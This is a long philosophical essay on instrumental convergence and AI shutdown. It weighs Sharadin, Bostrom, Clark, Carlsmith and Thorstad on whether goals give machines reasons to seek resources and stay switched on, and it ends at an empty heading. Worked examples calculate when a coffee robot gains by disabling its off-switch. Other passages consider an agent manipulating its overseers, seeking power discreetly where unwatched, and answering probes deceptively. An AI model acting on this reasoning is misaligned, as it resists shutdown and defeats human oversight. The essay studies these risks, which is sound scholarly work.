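The coffee robot has a reason to take means to delivering the coffee. It has a reason to disable the switch if that is part of an optimal plan, and otherwise perhaps not. For Omohundro's chess robot, which has no other final reasons, the optimal plan is the one that yields the most chess for the resources it uses. For an agent that also has reason to respect the people around it, asking them to wait may be better. As in the president's case, an agent can take a means it has no reason to take, so a prediction about what a machine will do could succeed even if Liberal Transmission is false. The prediction would still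 need a claim about which available action best serves the machine's goal.

### Three baselines for promotion

Sharadin disputes Bostrom's premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. He thinks a conclusion as alarming as Bostrom's shouldn't rest on what seems obvious, and asks for an account of what it takes to promote a goal that would support the premise. The premise can seem obvious because an agent can use energy directly, or sell it and spend the proceeds on whatever it does need.

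Most philosophers who have tried to explain promotion do so in terms of probability. On this view, an action promotes a goal *G* if P(*G* | the agent performs the action) is higher than some baseline. The baseline is difficult to specify, and Sharadin considers three proposals, using the example of a job-seeker called Artie.

On Mark Schroeder's account, an action promotes a goal only if it raises the chance of success above a baseline, which is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he contacts them again. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal. But doing nothing can't raise his chance above the baseline, so on this account it doesn't promote the goal.

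Stephen Finlay's baseline is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the action. Suppose that an email to the head of department or the dean would get Artie the job, and an email to the college president would lose it. If he doesn't write to the head of department, he will write to the dean. Writing to the head of department guarantees him the job, but he would have got it anyway, so this baseline implies that the email does nothing for his goal. This looks a little like Drug 2, where it was right to say "it would have happened anyway". But the doctor would give Drug 2 on top of Drug 1, while Artie would write to one person instead of the other.

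The remaining proposal, which Sharadin associates with Eden Lin, compares the chance of success just after the action with the chance just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly.

| Artie's plan | Chance he adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does | Contribution to the prior chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
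| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Adding the last column gives Artie's prior chance of getting tenure as about 0.911. If he publishes sporadically, his chance falls to 0.75, so on this account sporadic publication works against tenure. Sharadin calls this absurd, because publishing sporadically is a fairly good way to get tenure, though not the best.

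"Absurd" may be too strong. If Artie publishes sporadically, a colleague who had expected regular papers could reasonably say he was damaging his prospects, while a friend who had feared he would never publish could reasonably say he was improving them. Both seem right, because they are comparing sporadic publication with different alternatives.

### Promoting a goal by doing one thing rather than another

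In *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, Sharadin and Dellsén defend the contrastive account, arguing that an action promotes the satisfaction of a desire only as compared with other possible actions. In the version that uses probability alone, doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if and only if P(*G* | *A*) > P(*G* | *B*). When people say that something promotes a goal without naming an alternative, the context supplies the one they have in mind.

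This solves all the problems in Artie's case. Doing nothing rather than following up promotes his getting the job. Writing to the head of department rather than the president also promotes it, but writing to the head of department rather than the dean doesn't. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes his getting tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't.

If reasons depend on promotion, they must also be contrastive. In *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, Snedegar (2013) borrows an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. A friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but it is not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one.

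Sharadin uses another example about meals to explain why this matters for AI. For almost any goal Brett might have, eating human flesh would serve it better than eating poison. But it would be misleading to say that, whatever his goals, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people. He has a reason to do that rather than eat poison, which is worrying only if those are his only options.

Bostrom's premise is likewise incomplete until someone says what the agent would be doing instead of acquiring extreme resources. Sharadin considers two ways of completing it:

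- *Extreme resources rather than none.* He finds it very plausible that this promotes almost any goal. But the resulting reason is dangerous only if the agent must choose between everything and nothing, and people could prevent that by making moderate resources easy to get. He suggests that a universal basic income covering artificial agents would do it.
- *Extreme resources rather than moderate ones.* A reason of this kind would be dangerous in many situations, assuming that people are safe only if the agent stops at moderate levels. But he argues that the premise is now false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class had better not acquire a million.

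He concludes that the premise is true on some comparisons and dangerous on others, but that no one has found a comparison on which it is both. Arbital's example of a $20,000 plane ticket fits this pattern, because buying the ticket is better than staying at home but not better than buying the cheaper ticket.

### Promotion as fit

The main alternative to probability is fit. A goal, unlike a belief, is something the world is supposed to match. On a simple fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if the world matches the goal better with the action than it did before. In Sharadin's example, Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. Each grain she counts promotes her goal because it brings the world a little closer to what she wants.

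This account can handle goals that nobody could achieve, such as the goal of achieving nothing. Achieving that goal would be achieving something, so no action can raise the probability of success above zero. Yet someone with this goal seems to get closer to it by frustrating their other goals.

Sharadin argues that fit, or how closely the world matches a goal, doesn't support Bostrom's argument either. Acquiring vast resources does not by itself bring the world closer to one in which Sia has counted the sand. Similarly, an extra dollar does not make a millionaire's world a better match for the goal of buying gum. Having more resources does not change the fit unless the goal is partly about resources.

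This objection to the simple account proves too much. Buying flour doesn't, by itself, make the world more like one with a finished loaf in it. If fit depends only on an action's immediate result, hardly any preparation promotes anything, and Kenny has no instrumental reason to buy flour. If fit includes everything that later happens because of the action, buying flour promotes Kenny's goal, but getting the resources that enable Sia to finish her count might promote hers too.

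Supporters of fit already combine it with probability. In an earlier paper on promotion, Sharadin offered fit and raised probability as alternative ways for an action to promote a desire. Sharadin and Dellsén merge the two into expected fit, which is the sum of the fit between desire and world in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. Money can raise expected fit for someone who wants to count sand. Sharadin thinks his earlier objection applies to this account too, since it is also contrastive. The fit-based part of his argument therefore adds little, and the argument depends mainly on the claim about extreme and moderate resources.

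### Is having more rather than less enough?

A defender of Bostrom could drop the words "extreme" and "moderate" and claim only that, for most goals and at most levels, having somewhat more resources makes success more likely. If that held at every level, extreme resources would make success more likely than moderate ones, because "more likely than" is transitive. Brett's case has no similar sequence leading up to eating people. Eating people is better than eating poison, but eating vegetables is better than both for nearly any goal he might have.

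The gum example is a weaker objection to this claim than it seems. A dollar might not be enough if the price has gone up, and a millionaire can pay for a taxi if the shop is about to close. Few plans are certain to succeed, and spare resources can help when something goes wrong. Apart from goals like belonging to the middle class, it is hard to think of many that unused resources would make less likely to succeed, and for many goals they would very slightly improve the chances.

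But the insurance argument is about having resources, not acquiring them as Bostrom's conclusion requires. Sharadin draws this distinction himself, saying that he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail more disastrously.

Suppose, for example, that the coffee robot has a 10% risk of failing. Each extra unit of resources halves that risk, but fetching the unit adds one percentage point to the risk because of delays and accidents.

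| Extra units | Chance of failure if the robot already has them | Chance of failure if it must go and get them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 4.25% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 4.625% |
| 20 | almost 0% | about 20% |

In the middle column, more is always better. In the right-hand column, the robot does best by stopping at three units, and acquiring twenty is worse than acquiring none. Sharadin concedes that extreme resources are better than none, but even this can be false when the agent has to acquire them.

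A more capable robot could acquire resources more easily. If each unit added only a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of failure, instead of a full point, the robot would do best to stop at thirteen units rather than three. This result assumes that each unit halves the remaining risk. If the benefits shrank more slowly, the best number of units would rise faster as acquiring them became easier. But for goals that an agent can complete, the benefits must still shrink, because the chance of success can't rise above 100%.

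Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are different, and most of Bostrom's examples are of this kind. If each new unit of resources yields as many further digits as the last and is no harder to get, a robot that has reason to acquire one unit has reason to keep acquiring more. Such a goal may never count as achieved, so expected fit is a better measure than the chance of success. By that measure, extreme resources could promote the goal far more than moderate ones.

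Sharadin has two replies about open-ended goals. The first is that Bostrom meant his conclusion to hold for almost any goal, so he would have to show that most of the goals superintelligent agents might have are open-ended, and he hasn't. This is a good reply to the thesis as Bostrom stated it, but it is less reassuring about any particular machine, which might have an open-ended goal. The second reply distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Its strength depends on how great the obstacles to pursuit are, because an agent that could acquire vast resources easily and safely would have little reason to settle for a moderate amount.

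The argument also depends less on the word "rather" than it first appears to. Sharadin notes that Luke Elson has an account of promotion that avoids the baseline problems without being contrastive. On a very undemanding test, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than at least one available alternative would. Even this test handles Artie's case, since doing nothing, writing to the head of department and publishing sporadically all pass. If acquiring extreme resources makes success more likely than acquiring none, it passes too, and Bostrom's premise is true without a "rather than". But by this test Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, so knowing that an agent has this kind of reason tells us almost nothing about what it will do. To predict that an agent will acquire extreme resources, a defender has to show that doing so is better than every alternative the agent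 has, and no definition of promotion can establish that.

### Published responses

Nobody appears to have published a full reply to Sharadin's paper since it came out in October 2024. Philosophers had already disputed some of the ideas it builds on. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) defends the probabilistic view of promotion against an argument by Jeff Behrends, Joshua DiPaolo and Sharadin that it gives implausible results when a desire is certain to be satisfied. The 2017 paper doesn't address the contrast between extreme and moderate resources.

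Tarsney mentions the paper only in a footnote, as an example of scepticism about instrumental convergence, but his own approach could help a defender of convergence. He defines convergence by choices between two options, so his definition already includes the contrast. He treats gains in all-purpose resources as improvements whatever the agent's goal, though he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". He also shows that an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better for every goal than the alternative. This partly answers the point about pursuit, because some pursuit is worth the risk, though how much depends on the size of the gain and of the risk.

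Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also cites the paper in a footnote, and raises a further difficulty for arguments like Bostrom's. An agent may have many final goals, and what helps with one may get in the way of the rest. On the view Sharadin and Bostrom share, an agent has a reason to do anything that promotes even one of its goals. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi and also wants people to flourish could therefore have a reason to seize a power station, even if doing so would set back its goals overall. Thorstad argues that predicting what the machine will do requires starting from all of its goals and how it weighs them against one another.

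## Whether AI goals require survival and resources

A machine's goals can't conflict over whether it should stay on unless staying on serves at least one of them. Step 2 of the argument is that goals require survival and resources, or at least that these help achieve them. The stronger word, "require", has a precedent in Aristotle.

### Hypothetical necessity

Aristotle distinguished what must be so because of the natures of things from what must be so for a given end to come about. The second kind is hypothetical necessity. Bricks and beams do not form a house by their nature, but a house needs bricks, beams and a certain arrangement of them.

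Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the idea to AI. An AI system is an artefact, like a bed, and its ends come from outside it, through design, training and deployment. A bed has to be stable and roughly level because people made it for sleeping on, a purpose the wood itself doesn't have. If training rewards an AI system for long-range planning and its operators deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become hypothetically necessary, even though no designer asked for that. Fourie adds that some such behaviour will arise by accident, as when someone goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet a man who repays a debt. He concludes that instrumental goals are structural features of AI systems, and that people should manage them rather than try to remove them like software bugs.

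The bed example supports a weaker conclusion than this. A bed has to be level, but someone else levels it. The end requires that a certain condition hold, but not that any particular agent bring it about. If a system's task takes electricity, its operators can supply it, so the system doesn't need to acquire any. Whether a condition is necessary also depends on the end, the time available and the surroundings, and changing any of these can remove the necessity. Fourie himself suggests shortening planning horizons, which would make self-preservation and resource acquisition less necessary. In practice, managing these goals may sometimes amount to eliminating them.

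### Shutdown and entailment

Survival is a better candidate for strict necessity than resources, because operators can supply a robot's electricity but nobody can stay switched on in its place. Clark (2026) builds on this in *The Veto Variable*, counting a goal as non-trivial only if achieving it requires the agent to keep operating for some time with the goal unchanged. Switching the agent off before that time is up sets the goal back "by entailment". Because this follows from what the goal is, Clark needs no assumption about which goals are common.

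People who can switch the agent off or change its goal have a veto over it. Let *X* be how much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve if nobody uses the veto, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the expected loss if they do. The agent can expect to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *L* is positive and fixed, this amount falls as *v* rises, so the agent has an incentive to make a veto less likely.

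Clark calls this claim "nearly analytic" once he has attached demanding conditions to it. The goal must not consist in human welfare, and the agent must see no corrective value in oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* showed that an agent that is unsure of its objective can have a reason to keep its off switch. Clark points out that an agent that is certain of its objective can also have such a reason if it knows that it makes mistakes. A robot that sometimes takes the wrong corridor may deliver more coffee if someone can stop it and turn it round, in which case *L* is negative.

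Clark also accepts that an agent with an incentive may not act on it. The agent might respond to the veto by influencing or removing the people who hold it, making itself indispensable, or complying, and the best choice depends on the downsides of each. If people have little reason to switch the agent off, *v* is already low, so the agent has little to gain from lowering it further and compliance may be its best option.

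The entailment covers only goals that require the agent itself to keep operating. Clark concedes that his argument does not cover a goal the agent can delegate, or one it can achieve by starting an irreversible process.

### When survival is useful but not necessary

The principle that reasons transfer to necessary means can easily fail to apply to the coffee robot too. Suppose the coffee arrives with probability 0.98 if the robot stays on, and with probability 0.95 if someone switches it off and sends a replacement. Staying on is useful because it raises the chance of coffee by 0.03, but it isn't necessary, since the coffee will probably arrive anyway.

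Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press the off-switch unless the robot disables it. By Clark's formula, disabling the switch gains the robot 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.003. The table compares this with other cases.

| What follows a shutdown | Chance of coffee if the robot stays on | Chance of coffee after a shutdown | Gain from disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces the robot | 0.98 | 0 | 0.098 |
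| Another robot takes over | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| A conveyor belt is already carrying the coffee to the customer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| A better robot takes over | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.001 |

The gains are calculated as if disabling the switch had no downside. If disabling it brought a 1% risk of spilling the coffee, a robot with no replacement should still do so, but a robot with a replacement should leave the switch alone.

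The conveyor belt represents goals that are nearly complete. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that survival helps the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee.

Whether a goal requires an AI's survival also depends on whether the goal specifies who must achieve it. Any robot can achieve the goal "the customer has coffee", but if a robot's goal is "I bring the customer coffee", a replacement can't achieve it. People who set a task usually care only about the result, but training might still produce a system whose goal is to be the one that achieves it.

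Even when an agent's goal is only about the result, a replacement has to pursue the same result. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that an agent can have instrumental reasons to protect other agents with similar objectives, such as copies or later versions of itself. An agent that can be replaced may therefore have a reason to preserve something that shares its goals, rather than itself.

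The prospect of a replacement is therefore least reassuring when people object to the robot's goal itself, which is when shutdown matters most. If people switch the robot off because its battery is low, they will send another one for the coffee. But if they have decided that nobody should have coffee, they won't send a replacement, and the gain from disabling the switch is 0.098 again.

Nearly every goal requires some resources, but far fewer goals require more than the operators have already supplied. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs only enough charge for one trip. Calculating a million digits of pi takes a limited amount of energy, but a system trying to calculate as many digits as possible could always use more.

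### Power as useful "almost by definition"

Carlsmith makes a case for convergence that doesn't rely on strict necessity. It belongs to a longer argument with six premises:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents, which behave as their designers intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
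4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith considers capable systems that make plans and understand the world about as well as humans do, including what would happen if they got more computing power or prevented a shutdown. He expects that if such a system plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, it will by default also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, at least in some circumstances, because power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, and "is so almost by definition". An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

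The phrase "almost by definition" can make this sound more certain than it is. If "power" just means the ability to achieve one's goals, power is useful to every agent, but we still have to find out what gives a particular agent power. A robot with a good replacement, for example, gains very little by staying on. If "power" means money, computing resources and influence over people, its usefulness depends on the goal and the situation.

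Carlsmith agrees that his thesis is empirical. As an early example, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked away ramps they didn't need themselves so that the seekers couldn't use them to climb over the hiders' walls. This shows that training can teach agents to control resources when doing so helps them win. But the game was competitive and full of useful objects, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

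He also describes an exception to his thesis, an AI system that runs an electrical grid meant to supply two towns but sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. The system could pursue this faulty objective without considering plans to take over more computers, or its criteria could rank such plans very low. Training might produce systems like this, since developers would penalise any power-seeking they noticed. Carlsmith suspects that training them this way would be difficult, because the system would have to understand how power could serve its objective and yet consistently ignore this when planning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that penalties could instead teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

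### The strength of the reason and the agent's other goals

Step 4 is the further claim that if survival or power would help an agent, the reason to pursue it prevails over the agent's other reasons. Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe need a third claim beyond Goal Realization (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things). He calls it Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if the agents succeeded.

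Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank. Few people would, and fewer still try to gain control over all of humanity. He thinks people don't try to take over the world partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

What people find appealing is weak evidence about machines, but Thorstad's point about competing goals applies to any agent with more than one goal. Thorstad therefore says the argument about shutdown needs a claim about whole sets of goals, namely that self-preservation helps an agent achieve a wide range of such sets.

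Suppose the coffee robot has a second goal, which is to leave its off-switch alone. It values a delivered coffee at 1 and leaving the switch alone at 0.1. If there is a 10% chance of a shutdown and no replacement robot, disabling the switch gains 0.098 and loses 0.1, so the robot leaves it alone. If there is still no replacement but someone is already reaching for the switch, so that shutdown is otherwise certain, disabling it gains 0.98, and the robot does so. If a replacement is available, disabling the switch gains only 0.03 even when someone is reaching for it, so the robot lets the person press it. Staying on is necessary for the coffee in the first two cases, but the robot disables the switch only in the second. With the same two goals, what it does depends on their weights and the circumstances.

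In a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), Sharadin also argues that the dangerous convergent reasons Bostrom describes, if they exist, are likely to be very weak, "potentially maximally weak". The replacement example shows one way this could happen, since the reason to stay on is only as strong as the difference that staying on makes. But even a weak reason is enough to move an agent that has no reason against acting. For example, a robot that cares only about coffee will disable its switch for a gain of 0.003 if doing so has no downside.

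Clark argues that giving an agent the goal of human welfare would rule out destroying humanity but not manipulating the people who hold the veto. The agent might expect those people to interfere with the good it could do, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or face political pressure. If there were a thousand overseers and a billion people whose welfare counted equally, depriving every overseer of all welfare would reduce the total by only a millionth.

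Clark's conclusion depends on what welfare includes. If living under a machine that nobody can overrule makes a person worse off, all billion people suffer that loss. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes also has a reason to leave them in control.

Thorstad also points out that, to support fears of catastrophe, the argument has to show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe if they were left running. But a catastrophe would greatly set back many of the goals an agent might have, so an agent with such goals might do better by letting people switch it off.

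### The argument from misalignment

Defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often reply that AI agents will lack the goals that would restrain them. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and finds a version of it in Carlsmith's report. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that such agents would be likely to pursue things such as power to a catastrophic degree.

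Thorstad objects that no single sense of "misaligned" makes both premises easy to accept. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since nobody wanted it to have that goal, but it would be unlikely to try to take over the world. He suggests two stronger senses that would support the second premise. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. Anyone making the argument then has to show that people will deploy agents like these.

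The evidence for misalignment includes cases in which developers rewarded the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Other agents learned goals that worked in training but not elsewhere. One that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Defenders add that unwanted goals are hard to detect in complex systems.

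Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, a scenario from Russell. The model answered no and explained why this would be wrong.

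The answer shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would act if it had that aim. As Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity wouldn't further that aim by saying so. A safe system and a deceptive one could therefore give the same answer. He is more convincing about scale. Hoarding keys is far less extreme than sacrificing humanity for power, and defenders of the convergence argument need to explain why mistakes in training would become that serious.

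### Open-ended goals and high stakes

One explanation is that some goals have no natural stopping point. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann focus on agents with broad goals, whose instrumental goals would cover much larger scales and longer periods than a trip for coffee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, make a similar case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, perhaps millions, and they think leaving people happy, alive and free would not be the best way to achieve any of them. They also expect some of its preferences to be open-ended, so it could always use more resources.

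Thorstad takes the fact that an agent has many goals as a reason to doubt that it would seek power no matter what it had to sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares's picture suggests that having many goals could make an agent more dangerous. If each goal has an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, an agent with a hundred goals has about a 63% chance of having at least one open-ended goal. This weakens Sharadin's reply that Bostrom never showed most goals to be open-ended, because one such goal may be enough to make an agent dangerous. But an agent with a hundred goals is also more likely to have some that count against harming people.

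An open-ended goal could still produce what Thorstad calls rapid swamping. Suppose an agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million units and gains one unit for every star whose resources it uses. Once it can reach more than a million stars, the gain outweighs the loss. Our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion. A larger fixed penalty would only raise the number of stars required. Swamping would not occur if each additional star added less value, so that the total gain never reached a million, or if the agent refused to disempower people however large the gain.

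Yudkowsky and Soares say that current methods can produce a huge variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. That is a good reason not to rule out open-ended goals, but it doesn't show that such goals would override everything else an agent values.

High stakes can also make a risky bid for power worthwhile. Suppose an agent could either cooperate with people and have 1% of all available resources, or try to take over and get everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If its goal benefits equally from every unit of resources, trying to take over is better whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If its goal can't use more than 1% of the resources, trying to take over is never better.

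The stakes for people also affect how much evidence of safety they should demand. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input from one that would not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. He says that only the actual inputs matter in the end, but that it is "a red flag" if a system would seize power in other possible circumstances. For example, with no replacement available, the coffee robot that cares a little about leaving its switch alone would pass any test with only a 10% chance of a shutdown, but would disable the switch as soon as someone reached for it.

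## Whether having a goal commits an agent to it

The calculations about the coffee robot assumed that it has some reason to deliver coffee. That assumption rests on step 1 of the argument, which is that an agent with a goal has a reason to achieve it. Transmission principles can only pass on a reason that already exists, so if step 1 fails, the robot's goal gives it no reason to stay switched on, even if it must do so to deliver the coffee.

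Step 1 looks weakest for the goals that worry people most. A stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On a value-based view, reasons come from what is worth doing, and the trillionth paperclip is not worth making, so the AI has no reason to make it or to get the steel for it. On a desire-based view, an agent's own aims give it reasons, so the AI has a reason to get steel just as a doctor who wants to cure people has a reason to get medicine.

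### Can a goal create a reason?

Raz takes the value-based side. He says a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone by making it his goal to kill them. The goal gives him no reason at all to buy poison, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. So Raz's facilitative principle covers only ends worth pursuing.

The worry behind this is that reasons would be too easy to come by if people always had a reason to take the known, necessary means to whatever they intend. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, calls this the Bootstrapping Problem. Nobody has a reason to drink a glass of petrol, but on that assumption, someone who formed the bizarre intention of filling their stomach with any liquid would acquire one.

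Raz thinks that goals make some difference. Someone might have equally good reasons to collect stamps and to learn Beethoven's piano sonatas, and choose the stamps. Buying a rare stamp then has a point for them that it wouldn't have for a pianist. Raz suggests that goals activate conditional reasons people already have. But in a reply to his critics, he describes the ends that do this as worthwhile ones, so the paperclip maker's goal would activate such reasons only if making paperclips is worth something.

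J. L. Mackie and James Dreier both defended desire-based views. In a passage that Raz quotes, Mackie wrote that the reason for taking a means lies in its causal connection with the desired end, and that the "ought" depends on the desire. Dreier held that if you desire something and believe an action will achieve it, you ought to perform that action.

These philosophers have a partial answer to the petrol example. Desires are harder to create than intentions, and few people could make themselves want a stomach full of just any liquid. The murderer is a harder case for them, because he may really want his victim dead. They have to say that he has a reason to buy poison but that other reasons heavily outweigh it, as defenders of Weak Necessity say about the old don. Rippon doubts that calling such reasons very weak solves the problem. Someone who pursues a bizarre end efficiently can seem, in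 one way, just as rational as anyone else, which is hard to explain if the reasons they are responding to barely matter.

Sharadin accepts a goal-relative view in his reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, and on such a view step 1 is close to true by definition. But "reason" then loses most of its authority. Saying that the paperclip maker has a reason to get steel means little more than that steel would serve its goal. This may be all Bostrom needs, since he wanted to predict what such a machine would do, not to justify it. However, he then needs some link between "steel would serve its goal" and "it will get steel", and the obvious candidate is the machine's rationality.

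### Coherence as a substitute

Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she never intends to make one. There is something wrong with her position, whether or not the car is worth having. A would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison has the same fault, even though it is better that he fails. Rippon calls people "clever" if they take the means to ends they have no reason to pursue, and "obtuse" if they fail to take the means to their own ends.

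Means-end coherence lets us criticise the obtuse murderer without saying that he had a reason to buy poison. It comes in two versions:

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end, you must take the necessary means to it.
- Wide scope: you must see to it that, if you intend an end, you take the necessary means to it.

The narrow and wide readings sound alike, but the "must" governs different things. On the narrow reading, a man who intends to poison someone must buy poison. On the wide reading, the requirement applies to his intention and action together, and it rules out only one of the four combinations, which is intending to poison someone but not buying poison.

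| Intends the end | Takes the necessary means | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Rippon defends the wide reading, which he states as the claim that there is a reason to make it true that, if you intend the end, you take the means. He compares this with the claim that, necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. Even if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, because the cat could have been elsewhere. Likewise, the wide reading and the murderer's intention don't together imply that he has a reason to buy poison.

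Raz argued that a reason to avoid intending an end without taking the necessary means gives an agent a reason to take those means. Suppose a man intends a murder and must buy poison to commit it. If he has a reason to avoid intending the murder without buying the poison, he can comply either by buying the poison or by giving up the intention. On Raz's view, people have reason to do whatever brings them into line with the reasons they have. The man therefore has a reason to buy the poison and another to give up the murder, although he has no reason to do both.

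Rippon points out that this argument does not depend on what the murderer actually intends. If the inference were valid, it would give everyone a reason to take the means to every possible end, including ends that nobody has. He tests the inference by supposing a different principle, that there is always a reason to speak the language of the country you are in. It follows that there is a reason to speak French if you are in France. Raz's form of inference would turn this into a reason to speak French and a reason to stay out of France, even for someone in England with no plans to travel.

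According to Rippon, the mistake is to replace "if" with "or". Philosophers often restate the wide-scope principle as "take the means or give up the end", which can suggest a separate reason for each. If the instructions on a ready meal say to microwave it for 4 minutes or bake it for 30, they recommend each method. But "Speak French if you are in France" recommends neither speaking French nor staying out of France. This second example is convincing even if Rippon is wrong about the English word "or". The restatement is harmless as a description of which combinations are coherent.

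Raz explains the fault of the woman with the car as a malfunction, without appealing to a special kind of reason. Her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly, and this makes her a less effective agent. The malfunction may lead to a better result, as it does with the obtuse murderer, but that is luck. If such people had a reason to repair the incoherence by taking the means, bootstrapping would return, so Raz has to explain why they have no such reason. He answers that there is no reason to avoid contradictions as such. When people discover that two of their beliefs conflict, they learn that at least one is false, but not which one to drop.

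This account is more useful for predictions about AI than the debate about reasons. A very capable planner would seldom fail to take the means to its ends, whether or not those ends are worth anything, because failing to do so is a failure of the capacity that makes it a capable planner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a stronger suggestion, that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or desire something. If so, a machine that never took any step towards making paperclips wouldn't have had the goal of making them.

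### Complying by giving up the goal

The last row of the table poses a problem for the AI argument. A paperclip maker that needs steel can stay coherent by getting the steel or by ceasing to intend to make paperclips, and coherence favours neither option. R. Jay Wallace, who helped develop the wide-scope view, said explicitly that people can comply by giving up the end. Raz agrees that someone who has really abandoned an end, perhaps without being fully aware of it, isn't being irrational. He sees nothing inherently wrong with changing course, though he says that someone who does so every other day is indecisive, which is a defect in an agent.

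Rippon thinks Wallace's remark is a mistake, because giving up an end can remove an agent's incoherence without changing the agent's reasons. Suppose you have good reason to look after your teeth, and this requires a visit to the dentist. You become irrationally frightened, and to avoid the visit you give up the intention of looking after your teeth. Rippon grants that you are no longer instrumentally irrational. But you still have a reason to look after your teeth, and therefore a reason to see the dentist.

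This seems right about teeth. It also shows that, on a value-based view, little would commit the paperclip maker to its goal. It had no independent reason to make paperclips, so it could stop intending to make them without ignoring a reason or breaking a rule of coherence.

The narrow reading also allows an agent to drop its goal instead of taking the means, because it requires the agent to take the means only while it has the goal. Dropping the goal satisfies the requirement on the wide reading and stops it from applying on the narrow one, so a machine that does this is not incoherent on either reading. To predict that a machine will overcome obstacles to its goal rather than drop it, we need the further claim that the machine will keep its goal.

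Omohundro and Bostrom make that claim. It is the second item on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity, and the usual argument for it treats having the goal as a means to achieving it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that an agent makes its end more likely to be achieved by ensuring that future versions of itself pursue the same goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and by that test it will normally keep its current goal.

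*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the same argument about machines whose goal is a utility function. Such a machine might be able to alter the function. But if it aims only to maximise the function, and can predict which actions would alter it, it will never choose those actions.

### The timing problem

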